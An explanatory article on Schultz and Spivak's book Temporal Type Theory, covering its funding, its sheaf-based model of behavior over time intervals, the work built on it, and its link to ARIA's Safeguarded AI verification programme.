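# Temporal Type Theory by Patrick Schultz and David Spivak: specifying how systems behave over time

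## What problem does the book address, and who paid for the work?

*Temporal Type Theory*, by Patrick Schultz and David Spivak, is a mathematics monograph about systems whose parts interact over time. It presents a logic for stating what such a system should do and proving that the system does it. Schultz and Spivak wrote the book while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and posted a preprint in October 2017. Birkhäuser published the e-book on 29 January 2019 and the 235-page hardcover about two weeks later.

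One of the book's examples is a heating system that consists of a thermostat, a furnace and a room. The thermostat reads the room's temperature and signals the furnace, the furnace warms the room, and the thermostat reads the new temperature. Each part comes with a guarantee. Suppose, for illustration, that the thermostat sends an "on" signal within a second of the temperature falling below 18 degrees, the furnace gives full heat within a minute of the signal, and the room loses at most a tenth of a degree a minute. The person who lives there wants a guarantee about the whole system, such as the room never getting colder than 17 degrees. With these numbers the room can cool by only about another tenth of a degree before the heat arrives, so the guarantee seems to hold as long as full heat outpaces the loss and the thermostat does not switch the furnace off too early. Conditions like these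 are easy to forget, and a real system has far more than three parts.

Schultz and Spivak use the term "behavior contract" for a guarantee of this kind: a proposition about the signals at a component's ports that the component always satisfies. Spivak (2016), in *Pixel matrices and other compositional analyses of interconnected systems*, a grant proposal to the US Air Force, compared such contracts to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which tells patients what they can safely combine the drug with. The proposal has a small worked case with two machines in a row. The first outputs False within five seconds of receiving three Trues in a row, and the second outputs True within two seconds of receiving a False. An engineer who knows nothing else about the two machines can conclude that the pair outputs True within seven seconds of receiving three Trues. (The proposal actually prints "two True's"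 in the conclusion, which does not follow. It is surely a slip, but it is also the sort of slip that a computer-checked proof would catch.)

Spivak calls an analysis "compositional" when the results for the parts are enough to compute the result for the whole. For example, the average age in each of several cities is not enough to compute the average age across all of them unless one also knows the populations. Feedback makes compositional analyses harder to find. A video camera pointed at its own screen does no damage, but a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker may, and Spivak asks whether one could calculate this difference in advance, without relying on someone's experience.

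### The ideas the book draws on

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a language exact enough that a proof can settle whether a design meets it. Temporal logic is a family of such languages that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "The furnace burns until the room reaches 20 degrees" means that the room reaches 20 degrees at some later time and that the furnace is burning at every moment between now and then. The heating system is a hybrid system, which means it mixes continuous change (the temperature) with discrete jumps (the switch).

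A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them and a rule for joining arrows end to end. Because joining is its basic operation, category theory is a natural candidate for a mathematics of assembling systems from parts. A type theory is a formal language in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "proposition"; in the book, a type can also be a kind of behavior over time. Lean and Coq are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, and both use a type theory as their language. The book's theory has a standard core, so a user could work with it in one of these programs after adding some axioms.

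The logic is constructive, which means that one may not assume "P or not P" for every statement P. Over an hour, for example, a furnace might burn for thirty minutes and then stop. In the book's logic, a statement holds over an interval only if it holds over every part of that interval, so "the furnace is on" does not hold over the hour. Its negation holds only if the furnace is on during no part of the hour, so it fails too, and "on or not on" therefore does not hold for the hour as a whole.

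### One system, several kinds of mathematics

The problem that guided the work was how to keep aircraft a safe distance apart in the US National Airspace System. This depends on radar, pilots, the aircraft's engines and control surfaces, and the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an onboard device that alerts the pilot to a nearby aircraft and suggests a maneuver. Each aircraft's position roughly follows a differential equation in which the pilot supplies some of the quantities, such as the rate of climb. TCAS issues discrete alerts, so it is better described by an automaton (a machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them). The pilot generally follows the advice after some delay, and the aircraft's new positions then determine the next advice. Schultz and Spivak regard this combination of continuous motion, discrete signals and delay as the essence of the problem.

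Differential equations, automata and delays each have a well-developed mathematics, but they are difficult to combine. *Abstraction, Composition and Contracts* (Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan, 2018), a companion paper for engineers, describes how this difficulty arises in practice. When designers connect subsystems that different teams have modeled in different ways, they have to pick a common model for the whole, and they pick it case by case. Alberto Speranzon and Srivatsan Varadarajan worked at the aerospace company Honeywell, and the three wrote that in industry the choice is often subjective and informal, which makes the result hard to reuse.

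The theory of hybrid systems is the obvious candidate for a common model. Speranzon and colleagues acknowledge its merits but object that designers must decide at the start what the discrete and continuous states are, which conditions trigger a jump, and how a jump changes the continuous quantities. These decisions are hard for a large system, and if all the parts happened to be automata, the designer would want a completely different common model. Engineers can also work from contracts alone and leave out the inner models. But the contracts may be in different formal languages, and then the same problem returns when someone has to work out the contract for the whole system.

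The problem persisted after the book. In *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*, Bakirtzis, Vasilakopoulou and Fleming (2021) were still looking for ways to connect a system's requirements, behavior and architecture, which engineers usually model in separate formalisms. They stressed the early stages of design, when there is only a model and no system to test yet.

Schultz and Spivak wanted to build what they call a "big tent", with one mathematical setting in which people could embed many existing models of systems, and one logic in which they could embed many existing temporal logics, so that all of these could be compared and used together. They say they do not mean to compete with the older approaches. The aim is modest in one respect, because an embedding shows only that one can restate an old model in the new language, not that anything becomes easier to prove.

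### Honeywell, NASA and the Air Force

Honeywell researchers saw a use for category theory in NextGen, the modernization of US air traffic control, and contacted Spivak at MIT, according to *Safety in the National Airspace System*, a case study from the Topos Institute, where Spivak later worked. Honeywell and Spivak wrote a joint proposal to NASA in 2013. Many of the book's ideas began to take shape in 2015 and 2016, when Schultz and Spivak worked closely with Christina Vasilakopoulou, then a postdoc in the group. The three wrote the 2016 paper "Dynamical Systems and Sheaves", an earlier version of the approach.

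Schultz and Spivak credit three grants in the book's acknowledgments, one from NASA and two from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research. *Grants*, a list on Spivak's website, gives the title for each grant number, and an appendix to the 2016 proposal includes budgets for the two projects that were already running.

| Funder | Title | Number | Period | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
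| Air Force | Categorical approach to agent interaction | FA9550-14-1-0031 | December 2013 to November 2018 | $920,000 |
| Air Force | Pixel matrices and other compositional analyses of interconnected systems | FA9550-17-1-0058 | Five years, from a 2016 proposal | No sum in the proposal |
| NASA, through Honeywell | Category-theoretic approaches for the analysis of distributed systems | NNH13ZEA001N | June 2014 to May 2017 | $300,000 (MIT's part) |

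These are the sums that Spivak budgeted. They are not official award records, and what the agencies finally paid may differ.

The Air Force funded the book, but a NASA project also contributed to it. In 2016 Spivak was spending nine months a year on the first Air Force grant and half a month on the NASA project. Most of the NASA salary money, about $132,000 of $142,000, went to a postdoc. The air traffic problem came from the NASA project, which Spivak described as applied research on the safe separation of aircraft. He described the new Air Force proposal as fundamental mathematics, some of whose ideas had come out of the NASA work.

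The Air Force proposals have much broader aims. Spivak (2013), in *Categorical approach to agent interaction*, set out to model networks of interacting agents, such as nervous systems, computer networks, businesses and militaries. Half of the plan concerned how two agents, or two databases, could build a shared language. The other half was closer to what became the book. Spivak planned to provide a formula for how a whole system responds, given how each part responds to stimuli and how the parts connect. By January 2015 this second theme was prominent. Schultz (2015), in *A mathematical language for modular systems*, told an Air Force program review that modular systems are everywhere and need a mathematical foundation.

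The second Air Force grant is named after a technique that has little to do with time. One plots each equation in a system as a grid of black and white pixels, treats the grids as matrices, and multiplies them to get an approximate picture of all the solutions at once. Spivak discusses behavior contracts in the other half of the proposal and ranks them among the most important compositional analyses "for the coming age".

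Two details of the funding are less clear. The Topos Institute mentions a "multimillion dollar grant from the US government" for the work with Honeywell. MIT's budgeted part of the NASA project was $300,000, so if the larger figure refers to that project, most of the money must have gone elsewhere, presumably to Honeywell, which held the main contract. The institute also reports that Honeywell called the work a game-changer, but it chose that quotation for its own promotional page, so the praise is weak evidence that the method works. The companion paper acknowledges a NASA contract under a different number, NNL14AA05C. The book's number looks like that of a NASA call for proposals, and the paper's like that of the contract that followed, so the two probably refer to the same project.

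### What the companion paper showed

Speranzon and colleagues wanted to show engineers how the approach would work on a simplified collision avoidance system with three parts. The first is the collision logic, which receives the altitude and current maneuver of both aircraft at regular intervals and selects "climb", "descend" or "level flight". It advises climbing or descending only when the altitudes differ by less than a set minimum. The second is the pilot, whom they model as a rule that turns each instruction into one of three positions of the elevator, the control surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. They assume the pilot's delay is negligible, though the framework allows for delays. The third is the aircraft, which they model with a linear differential equation in four variables, including altitude.

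They then translate each part into the same form, an "abstract machine". For every length of time, an abstract machine has a set of possible behaviors, along with one map that reads off the input from each behavior and another that reads off the output. Once the parts are in this form, connecting them is simple. If *S*₁(ℓ) is the set of behaviors of length ℓ for the logic and pilot together, and *S*₂(ℓ) the corresponding set for the aircraft, then the behaviors of the whole are

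*S*(ℓ) = { (*s*₁, *s*₂) : output(*s*₁) = input(*s*₂) },

that is, all the pairs in which the elevator signal that leaves the first machine is the same as the one that enters the second. The result is a hybrid system, as one would expect, but nobody had to decide beforehand what its discrete and continuous states would be.

The paper also has an example of a contract for the aircraft: on "level" the pitch angle stays constant, on "climb" it increases at a fixed rate, and on "descend" it decreases at the same rate. There is no proof that the two aircraft stay apart. (The book does contain a safe separation proof, for a single airplane and the ground.)

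Speranzon and colleagues acknowledge that, for so simple an example, the approach "appears overwhelmingly complicated, with little or no gain". The logic can handle continuous motion without dividing it into steps, but it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every statement in it. People therefore have to find the proofs, perhaps with the help of a program such as Lean. There was also no software for the translation into abstract machines, although they thought much of it could be automated. They hope the approach will help with large systems, where an engineer could swap one component for another without choosing a new common model each time, but they could not attempt an example of that size without tools.

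## How can behavior be represented as a sheaf on intervals of time?

Each abstract machine in the companion paper has a set of possible behaviors for every length of time. Schultz and Spivak call such an assignment of sets to lengths a behavior type. They use the term broadly, to include all possible music, all boxing matches and everything a set of airplanes can do. The definition is easiest to follow if one starts with dated windows of time, such as the six seconds from time 0 to time 6, and removes the dates later.

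### Cutting and gluing

A behavior type *B* has a set *B*(*r*, *s*) of behaviors for each window (*r*, *s*), the stretch of time strictly between *r* and *s*. If *B* is the type of all movies, then *B*(0, 6) is the set of all six-second clips. Whenever one window contains a shorter one, a restriction map cuts each behavior over the longer window down to the shorter one. Cutting in two steps must give the same result as cutting once.

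A morphism from *B* to another behavior type *C* turns each behavior in *B* into one in *C* over the same window. Cutting a behavior to a shorter window and then applying the morphism must give the same result as applying the morphism first and then cutting. For example, one morphism takes a movie to its soundtrack. Systems interact through morphisms. When two singers follow the same drummer, each singer's behavior type has a morphism to the drumbeat, and a performance by one singer fits a performance by the other if both map to the same drumbeat.

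Gluing goes in the opposite direction, from short windows to long ones. Suppose several windows together cover a longer one, and each has a behavior that agrees with the others wherever the windows overlap. A behavior type is a sheaf if such behaviors always join in exactly one way into a behavior over the longer window. On the ordinary real line, two conditions, which Schultz and Spivak informally call composition and continuity, are enough to guarantee this.

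Composition gluing is about two overlapping windows, (*r*₁, *r*₃) and (*r*₂, *r*₄), where *r*₁ < *r*₂ < *r*₃ < *r*₄. A behavior over the combined window must amount to a pair of behaviors that agree on the overlap:

*B*(*r*₁, *r*₄) ≅ { (*b*′, *b*″) : *b*′ = *b*″ on (*r*₂, *r*₃) }.

Continuity gluing is about a single window and everything strictly inside it:

*B*(*r*, *s*) ≅ lim *B*(*r*′, *s*′), over all *r* < *r*′ < *s*′ < *s*.

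The limit on the right is the set of all consistent choices of a behavior for every window that stops short of both ends. The condition is that each consistent choice comes from exactly one behavior on the whole window. Bounded functions fail this condition because 1/*t* is bounded on every window that stops short of both ends of (0, 1), but not on (0, 1) itself.

The book keeps continuity and drops composition. This may seem odd, since most people would expect to be able to join two matching pieces of behavior.

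### A rule that short windows cannot test

The reason is that some perfectly sensible rules do not survive the joining. Schultz and Spivak use the example of "roughly monotonic" curves, for which samples taken at least 5 seconds apart must not decrease:

if *t*₁ + 5 ≤ *t*₂, then *f*(*t*₁) ≤ *f*(*t*₂).

The curve *f*(*t*) = 10 − *t* falls the whole time. It satisfies the rule over (0, 4) and over (2, 6), because neither interval contains two moments 5 seconds apart. The two pieces agree on (2, 4), so they glue into one curve over (0, 6). But this curve breaks the rule, since its value falls from 9.5 at time 0.5 to 4.5 at time 5.5.

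Roughly monotonic curves are therefore not a sheaf on the real line. If we forced composition by counting a curve as compliant whenever its two overlapping pieces are, the falling curve would count as compliant over (0, 6) and, by repeating the step, over a window of any length. Every curve would pass, because one can assemble any curve from pieces shorter than 5 seconds.

In this case, the glued curve does comply if the two windows overlap by at least 10 seconds. For any sample before the overlap and any sample after it, some moment in the overlap is then at least 5 seconds from both, so one can compare the samples in two steps, each inside one window. For other rules, no overlap is long enough. Suppose that the values of a curve may never differ by more than 5, and a curve rises from 0 to 4, stays there for an hour, and then rises to 8. A window that ends with the flat hour and a window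 that begins with it both satisfy the rule, but the whole curve breaks it because its values differ by as much as 8.

### The interval domain

To fix this, Schultz and Spivak change the space that represents time so that (0, 4) and (2, 6) no longer cover (0, 6). They replace the real line with the interval domain 𝕀ℝ, whose points are the closed intervals [*d*, *u*] of real numbers with *d* ≤ *u*. An ordinary moment *t* is the interval [*t*, *t*], so the new space still contains the real line.

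The points have an order: [*d*, *u*] ⊑ [*d*′, *u*′] when *d* ≤ *d*′ ≤ *u*′ ≤ *u*. This puts the shorter interval higher, which looks backwards at first. It makes sense if one regards an interval as an approximate reading of a moment, since a shorter interval is then a more precise reading. The basic open sets still correspond to windows, but each now consists of all the closed intervals that fit strictly inside the window:

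(*r*, *s*) = { [*d*, *u*] : *r* < *d* ≤ *u* < *s* }.

Every other open set is a union of these.

The point [1, 5] is in (0, 6), but it ends too late to be in (0, 4) and starts too early to be in (2, 6). So the union of the two shorter windows is no longer the whole of (0, 6). It lacks every interval that starts at 2 or earlier and ends at 4 or later, including [0.5, 5.5], the interval over which the falling curve breaks the rule.

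One can draw this by plotting each interval as a point above its midpoint, at a height equal to half its length. The window (0, 6) becomes a triangle with its base from 0 to 6 and its tip at height 3. The windows (0, 4) and (2, 6) become two smaller triangles with tips at height 2, which leave the upper middle of the large triangle uncovered. The point for [1, 5] is in this gap, above 3 at height 2.

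A family of windows covers (0, 6) only if every closed interval strictly inside (0, 6) fits into one of them. No finite family of shorter windows can cover it. For instance, (0, 5.9) and (0.1, 6) overlap almost completely, but [0.05, 5.95] fits into neither. An infinite family can, such as (0.1, 5.9), (0.01, 5.99) and so on. Continuity gluing deals with families like this one, and it is the only kind of gluing that a sheaf on the interval domain has to satisfy.

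### Removing the dates

The interval domain 𝕀ℝ still has an origin, and Schultz and Spivak object to that for two reasons. First, scientists assume that an experiment that works today will work tomorrow, other things being equal, so what can happen over a window should depend on its length, not its date. Second, behaviors at different times are hard to compare. The windows (0, 1) and (5, 6) have nothing in common in 𝕀ℝ, which makes it awkward even to define a delay, where one signal repeats another later.

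They therefore replace each window by its length. One gets from a window of length ℓ to one of length ℓ′ by shaving an amount *r* off the left end and an amount *s* off the right end, where

ℓ = *r* + ℓ′ + *s*.

Each way of cutting a behavior down to a shorter length has its own restriction map. One can cut a six-second behavior to four seconds by removing two seconds from the end (leaving the window (0, 4)), two from the beginning (leaving (2, 6)), or some from each. Because a shorter length can fit inside a longer one in many ways, the lengths form a category rather than a space.

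In the final definition, a behavior type consists of a set *B*(ℓ) for every length ℓ and a restriction map for every pair ⟨*r*, *s*⟩. It must satisfy continuity gluing over all the pairs in which *r* and *s* are both greater than zero. A window of length zero has exactly one behavior, so only positive lengths carry information. Equivalently, a behavior type is a sheaf on the interval domain with a consistent way of sliding every behavior along the time line.

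Behavior types and their morphisms form a topos, which Schultz and Spivak call ℬ. A topos is a category of sheaves. It resembles the category of sets closely enough to have its own logic, in which one can reason about behavior types as if they were sets with elements.

Some behaviors really do depend on the date, such as holidays. For these there is a behavior type called Time, which is the behavior of a perfect clock:

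Time(ℓ) = { (*d*, *u*) : *u* − *d* = ℓ }.

The clock reads *d* at the start of the window and *u* at the end. Over six seconds it might run from 12 to 18, or from −3 to 3. Shaving *r* off the left and *s* off the right leaves a clock that runs from *d* + *r* to *u* − *s*. Anyone who wants to mention the date has to mention a clock explicitly. A behavior type with a morphism to Time amounts to a sheaf on the interval domain, so one can put the dates back whenever one needs them. (The logic takes Time as its one primitive notion and has axioms for it.)

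Altogether the book uses four toposes, which differ in whether behaviors have dates and whether they must compose.

| | Matching behaviors always compose | Matching behaviors need not compose |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors have dates | Shv(ℝ), sheaves on the real line | Shv(𝕀ℝ), sheaves on the interval domain |
| Behaviors have only lengths | ℬ_π, the "pointwise" behavior types | ℬ, all behavior types |

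The toposes on the left are parts of the ones on the right, so the book still includes composable behaviors, such as the sheaf of curves that never decrease. In ℬ, composability is an extra property that a behavior type may have.

### Truth over a window

Schultz and Spivak describe properties of behaviors as "compliant when" questions, whereas in the category of sets a property of a number, such as being odd, is a yes-or-no question. For a given behavior over a given window, the answer is the collection of all the smaller windows on which the behavior complies. Formally, a truth value over a window of length ℓ is an open set of the interval domain inside (0, ℓ).

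For the falling curve and the 5-second rule, the truth value over (0, 6) contains every closed interval shorter than 5 seconds. In the drawing, this is the large triangle with its tip cut off at height 2.5. The truth value would be the full triangle if the curve complied over the whole window, and empty if it complied nowhere. Between these extremes, the upper edge of the shape can be any path that starts and ends at height zero and never slopes by more than 45 degrees. For the furnace that burns for half an hour and then stops, the truth value of "on or not on" over the hour is two smaller triangles side by side, which is why the statement does not hold for the hour as a whole.

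A proposition also counts as true over any window too short to refute it. For example, "If event *a* happens, event *b* will happen 10 seconds later" is true over any window shorter than 10 seconds, whatever happens in it. So a proposition may be true over a short window only because there wasn't enough time for it to fail.

It also means that every property one can express in the logic is what Schultz and Spivak call a safety property: if it holds over an interval, it holds over every subinterval. A property picks out some of the behaviors in a behavior type, and those behaviors must themselves form a behavior type, with restriction maps, so restricting a behavior that has the property gives another that has it. The connectives and quantifiers of the logic all preserve this. For instance, "*P* implies *Q*" holds over an interval only if *Q* holds over every subinterval on which *P* does.

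Statements with "eventually" can still be expressed, though temporal logicians usually contrast them with safety. Schultz and Spivak define "eventually *P*" to mean that it is not the case that *P* fails at every time from now on. They use the double negation to agree with classical temporal logic, and for that they also assume that *P* or its negation holds at each time. Like every other formula, this one must hold over all parts of any interval over which it holds. It therefore cannot simply mean that *P* happens somewhere in the interval, because a shorter interval inside it could miss the event.

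### Whole timelines and windows

Treating a system as a set of possible behaviors is an older idea than the book. It is the basis of the behavioral approach to control theory, which the mathematician Jan Willems and his school founded. Zerz (2008) writes in *Behavioral Systems Theory* that this approach focuses on the set of a system's trajectories rather than on a particular set of equations.

In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems defines a system as a set *T* of times, a set *W* of signal values, and a set of allowed trajectories, each of which is a function from *T* to *W*. For Newton's second law, the times are the real numbers, the signal values are pairs of a position and a force, and the allowed trajectories are those in which the force always equals mass times acceleration. Willems calls a model "an exclusion law" because it separates what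 can happen from what cannot. He objects to dividing the variables into inputs and outputs at the outset. In a heated metal bar, for example, the heat flow may cause the temperature, but the temperature may also cause the heat flow through radiation.

Schultz and Spivak regard their work as close to the behavioral approach. The main difference is that they specify a set of behaviors for every window, whereas a trajectory in that approach lasts forever if its times are all the real numbers. They find windows more natural for applications, since nobody can observe an infinitely long behavior.

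The equation *f*′ = 1 + *f*² makes the difference concrete. Its solutions are the tangent function and its shifts in time. The tangent goes from minus infinity to plus infinity between −π/2 and π/2, so no solution can last longer than π. A window of length 3 has plenty of solutions, one of which rises from about −14 to about 14. A window of length 4 has none. If a trajectory has to run over the whole real line, the set of allowed trajectories is empty, and the equation looks no different from a contradiction such as *f* = *f* + 1. The behavior type keeps all the shorter solutions along with the fact that they cannot continue. (With the definition that Willems gives, one could choose a shorter set of times, but one would have to choose it in advance.)

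Dead ends like this also occur in more practical models. Schultz and Spivak mention a model of an ecosystem of wolves and deer, which may be in a state from which one species is bound to die out. No endless trajectory from that state has both species surviving, but both may still survive for years, and an analyst may want to study those years.

### What changed after the 2016 paper

Sheaves on lengths of time were already the basis of *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (2016) by Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou, who credit the mathematician William Lawvere with studying similar structures in 1986. The sheaves in that paper were also translation-invariant, but they differ from those in *Temporal Type Theory* in the gluing.

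In the earlier paper the windows are closed, and each point *p* in a window of length ℓ gives a cover by [0, *p*] and [*p*, ℓ]. Two behaviors join if the right end of one matches the left end of the other. This is composition gluing, with an overlap of length zero and no continuity condition. Two smooth curves can meet at a point and still form a corner, so the behavior of a smooth curve at an instant has to include its slope, and possibly higher derivatives, as well as its position. In the book, an instant contains no information.

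Schultz and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to find out when a system made of many parts still responds to its inputs in a determinate way. They call a machine "total" if every starting state and matching input allow at least one course of events, and "deterministic" if they allow at most one. Feedback can destroy both properties. For example, a box that instantly copies its input to its output is deterministic, but if its output is connected to its own input, any signal is possible, so it is no longer deterministic. To prevent this, they require a machine's current state to also fix its output for some short time ahead. They prove that if all the parts meet this requirement, then however they are connected, the system is total if its parts are total and deterministic if its parts are deterministic. This question requires distinguishing inputs from outputs, which Willems wanted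 to avoid.

Behavior contracts were the weak point of the earlier setting. In the accepted journal version, Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou (2019) give the example of a contract that requires a machine to output a False within 5 seconds of receiving two Trues in a row. Every record of length 4 is too short to violate this contract, but some records of length 8 do. If contracts had to be sheaves, any two valid records with matching ends would join into a valid one, so the contract would rule nothing out. Schultz and colleagues therefore made contracts presheaves, which have restriction maps but no gluing condition, while machines remained sheaves. This put behaviors and the rules about them in different categories.

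The book removes this split. Once composition gluing is gone, the contract and the machine can both be behavior types in ℬ, and the logic of ℬ applies to both. (The book's discussion of related work describes ℬ as a part of the 2016 topos of sheaves. This is probably a slip, because every sheaf in that topos satisfies composition gluing, and the book's formal definition of ℬ requires only continuity.)

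## What has been built on the book, and what does it offer AI safety?

The gentlest introduction to the book's ideas is the last chapter of *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook on applied category theory. Fong and Spivak open the chapter by asking how one can prove that a machine is safe. They model behavior as sheaves on intervals of time, introduce the logic that comes with such sheaves, and refer readers to *Temporal Type Theory* for a much more detailed version.

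Later researchers have mostly used the sheaves without the logic. Two of the main projects started from the 2016 paper by Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou rather than the book.

### Solve first or connect first?

David Jaz Myers, a mathematician then at Johns Hopkins University, makes the most direct use of the book in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2020). Myers gives a general definition of a system that interacts with its surroundings. Such a system has a space of states, a map that reads off an output from each state, and an update rule that turns a state and an input into a change of state. The definition covers automata and differential equations, as well as Markov decision processes, in which an action changes the state with certain probabilities.

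One of Myers's examples has a population *r* of rabbits and a population *f* of foxes:

d*r*/d*t* = α*r* − β*r* and d*f*/d*t* = γ*f* − δ*f*.

Rabbits breed at rate α and foxes eat them at rate β. Foxes breed at rate γ and die at rate δ. The rabbit and fox systems connect when the number of foxes determines how fast rabbits disappear (β = *cf*) and the number of rabbits determines how fast foxes breed (γ = *kr*). This gives the standard predator-prey equations.

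There are two ways to work out what the populations can do together. One is to substitute first and then solve the combined equations. The other is to solve each equation separately, for every way its inputs could vary over time, and keep only the pairs of solutions in which, at every moment, β is *c* times the number of foxes and γ is *k* times the number of rabbits. Myers shows, in a proof sketch, that both methods always give the same results.

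The second way uses the book's topos, ℬ. A system's solutions of each length form a set, and together these sets make up a behavior type in ℬ. The proof relies on the simple system d*s*/d*t* = 1, which is in effect a clock. A solution of length ℓ of any other system amounts to a map from a clock that runs for time ℓ into that system, and such maps are easy to track when systems are connected.

Myers uses the book's behavior types to represent solutions, but does not use its logic. Myers starts with inputs, outputs and an explicit law of change, whereas Schultz and Spivak start with the behaviors. The result about behavior types covers only continuous time. Markov decision processes belong to the general framework, but Myers does not turn them into behavior types.

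### Contracts without time

Vasilakopoulou, who had helped to develop the earlier version of the theory, went on to apply its contracts to a drone. Bakirtzis, Fleming and Vasilakopoulou (2020), in *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory*, adapt the contracts of the 2016 paper and remove time from them. A contract becomes a set of allowed pairs of an input and an output. If *R* is the contract for one machine and *S* the contract for the next in line, the contract for both is

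{ (*x*, *z*) : for some *y*, (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R* and (*y*, *z*) ∈ *S* }.

The drone consists of a sensor, a controller and the flight dynamics, connected in a loop. Suppose the signal from the dynamics to the sensor has to stay between −35 and 35 degrees. A designer can write this limit into the contract for the dynamics, as a limit on its output, or into the contract for the sensor, as a limit on its input. The contract for the whole drone is the same either way, since the formula keeps only the values that both parts allow. But with the second choice, nothing prevents the dynamics from producing 40 degrees, which would violate the sensor's contract. Bakirtzis and colleagues warn that the combined contract describes what one can observe while the system keeps running, so the designer has to make sure separately that it does.

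This is a trap for any theory that combines parts by keeping the behaviors that match, including the book's. If two parts have no matching behaviors at all, every contract for the combined system is true, because there is no behavior to break it. (The 2016 paper's condition that a machine be "total" addresses this problem.)

Bakirtzis and colleagues leave time, the book's main subject, to future work. This makes their contracts simple enough to work out by hand, and they can compare these with the assume-guarantee contracts that engineers already use.

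### Records that change over time

*Towards a Unified Theory of Time-Varying Data* (Bumpus, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2024) uses sheaves on intervals to describe records rather than machines. One example is the set of ice cream companies in Venice. In the first year there are four, *a*₁, *a*₂, *b* and *c*. By the second year *b* has closed, *a*₁ and *a*₂ have merged, and a new company has opened. A list of names for each year would not show the merger. A sheaf also has a set for the interval between the two years, here {*a*₁, *a*₂, *c*}, with a map to each year's list. The map to the second list sends both *a*₁ and *a*₂ to the merged company.

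Bumpus and colleagues build on the sheaves of the 2016 paper, which satisfy the composition gluing condition that the book dropped. Curves that obey the book's 5-second rule would therefore not form a sheaf in their sense. This difference matters little for a list of companies but would matter for a specification with a deadline.

By September 2026 this research had moved further from the book. *Time-Varying Data as Sheaves* (Leal, Bumpus and colleagues, 2026) cites nothing by Schultz or Spivak. It surveys the research and adds new applications, including groups of machines whose communication links change as they operate.

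One offshoot of the book includes a temporal logic that runs on a computer. In *Temporal sheaf theory for reconciling temporal complexity within public health modeling*, Niu, Osgood and colleagues (2026) treat time as advancing in steps. Over one step, a statement has five possible truth values: false at both ends, true only at the start, true only at the end, true at both ends but not throughout, or true throughout. The fourth value is useful for describing a patient who is infected in two successive weeks but recovers in between. The same mathematics can be used in contact tracing to look for chains of infection in which the meetings happen in the right order, since A can infect C through B only if A meets B no later than B meets C.

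Niu and colleagues, who do not cite the book, have implemented "and", "or" and "implies" in the software library Catlab.jl, but not yet "for every" or "there exists". The 5-second rule starts with "for every two times", so users cannot yet enter it.

### Lean and Coq

Schultz and Spivak expected that people could use their theory in a proof assistant after adding some axioms. Nobody seems to have published such a version in Lean, Coq or Agda, another proof assistant based on type theory.

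The quick way to use the book's logic in a proof assistant would be to enter the axioms and start proving theorems, but a mistake in one axiom could make every statement provable. The slower way would be to construct ℬ in the proof assistant too and check that the axioms hold in it, as Schultz and Spivak did on paper. In Lean, a user also could not simply borrow theorems from the mathematical library, because much of it uses the law "P or not P", which the book's logic lacks.

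Contracts themselves are probably not the hard part, since *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) presents a machine-checked theory of them for systems that mix computation with physical processes. Each contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, both of which can mention quantities that vary continuously over time. The paper has no evident connection to the book.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

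The book's connection to AI safety comes through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The book itself is not about AI. The closest its introduction comes to the subject is a remark that behavior types may suit adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as it runs, but Schultz and Spivak do not pursue this.

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argues in its "programme thesis", *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that the usual safety tests for AI can't give enough assurance. Evaluators ask a model a finite set of questions, and red teams of skilled users try to provoke unsafe output. Either method can reveal a problem, but if it finds none, users may still prompt the model in ways that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds for an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.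 Establishing such a bound requires a proof, because no finite set of tests can do it.

The plan was to build a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help people construct a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify what counts as safe in it. They would also search for a proof that a given AI system meets the specification when it acts in that model. A formally verified proof checker would then check the proof. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA calls this proof a proof certificate, meaning an efficiently checkable argument that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification.

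This has much the same structure as the book's example of the thermostat, the furnace and the room.

| Part | Safeguarded AI | *Temporal Type Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A world model: the possible states and how they change | Other components or a shared environment, each a behavior type |
| What one wants to trust | A controller, often a neural network | A component or a whole system |
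| Requirement | A specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm | A behavior contract, without probabilities |
| Combination | The controller acts in the world model | The parts' behaviors must agree on the signals they share |
| Evidence | A certificate that a program can check efficiently | A proof in the book's logic |

The book's logic has no probabilities, which is a serious limitation. Suppose a controller's contract is to keep the frequency of a power grid between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. In the book's logic, the contract holds only if no possible behavior of the grid breaks it. A storm that brings down every power line at once is possible, so the designer must either leave such storms out of the model or accept that the contract is false. With probabilities, the designer could include the storms and try to prove that the chance of the frequency going outside that range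 is, say, less than one in a million per year.

The programme's modeling language is also meant to handle cases where nobody knows the probabilities. The book can help here, because a set of possible behaviors can describe uncertainty without assigning probabilities.

Learned components are less of a problem in principle. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, points out that a neural network is a continuous function, so a language that can express such functions can express the network. In *Safeguarded AI*, a second programme thesis dated May 2026, she treats the difficulty as mainly practical. The same should be true of the book's theory, but it offers no special technique for proving anything about a function with millions of learned parameters.

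The programme's approach is to have AI find certificates that are easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of a system a number that never increases as the system runs. If the system starts in a state numbered 3, and every dangerous state has a number above 5, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Writing such a function by hand may be infeasible for a complicated system, but researchers can train a neural network to propose one and then check the proposal.

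### How close is the connection to the book?

Ammann's thesis ends with a list of 17 works for further reading, which includes *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* but not *Temporal Type Theory*. The people and institutions involved are stronger evidence of a connection.

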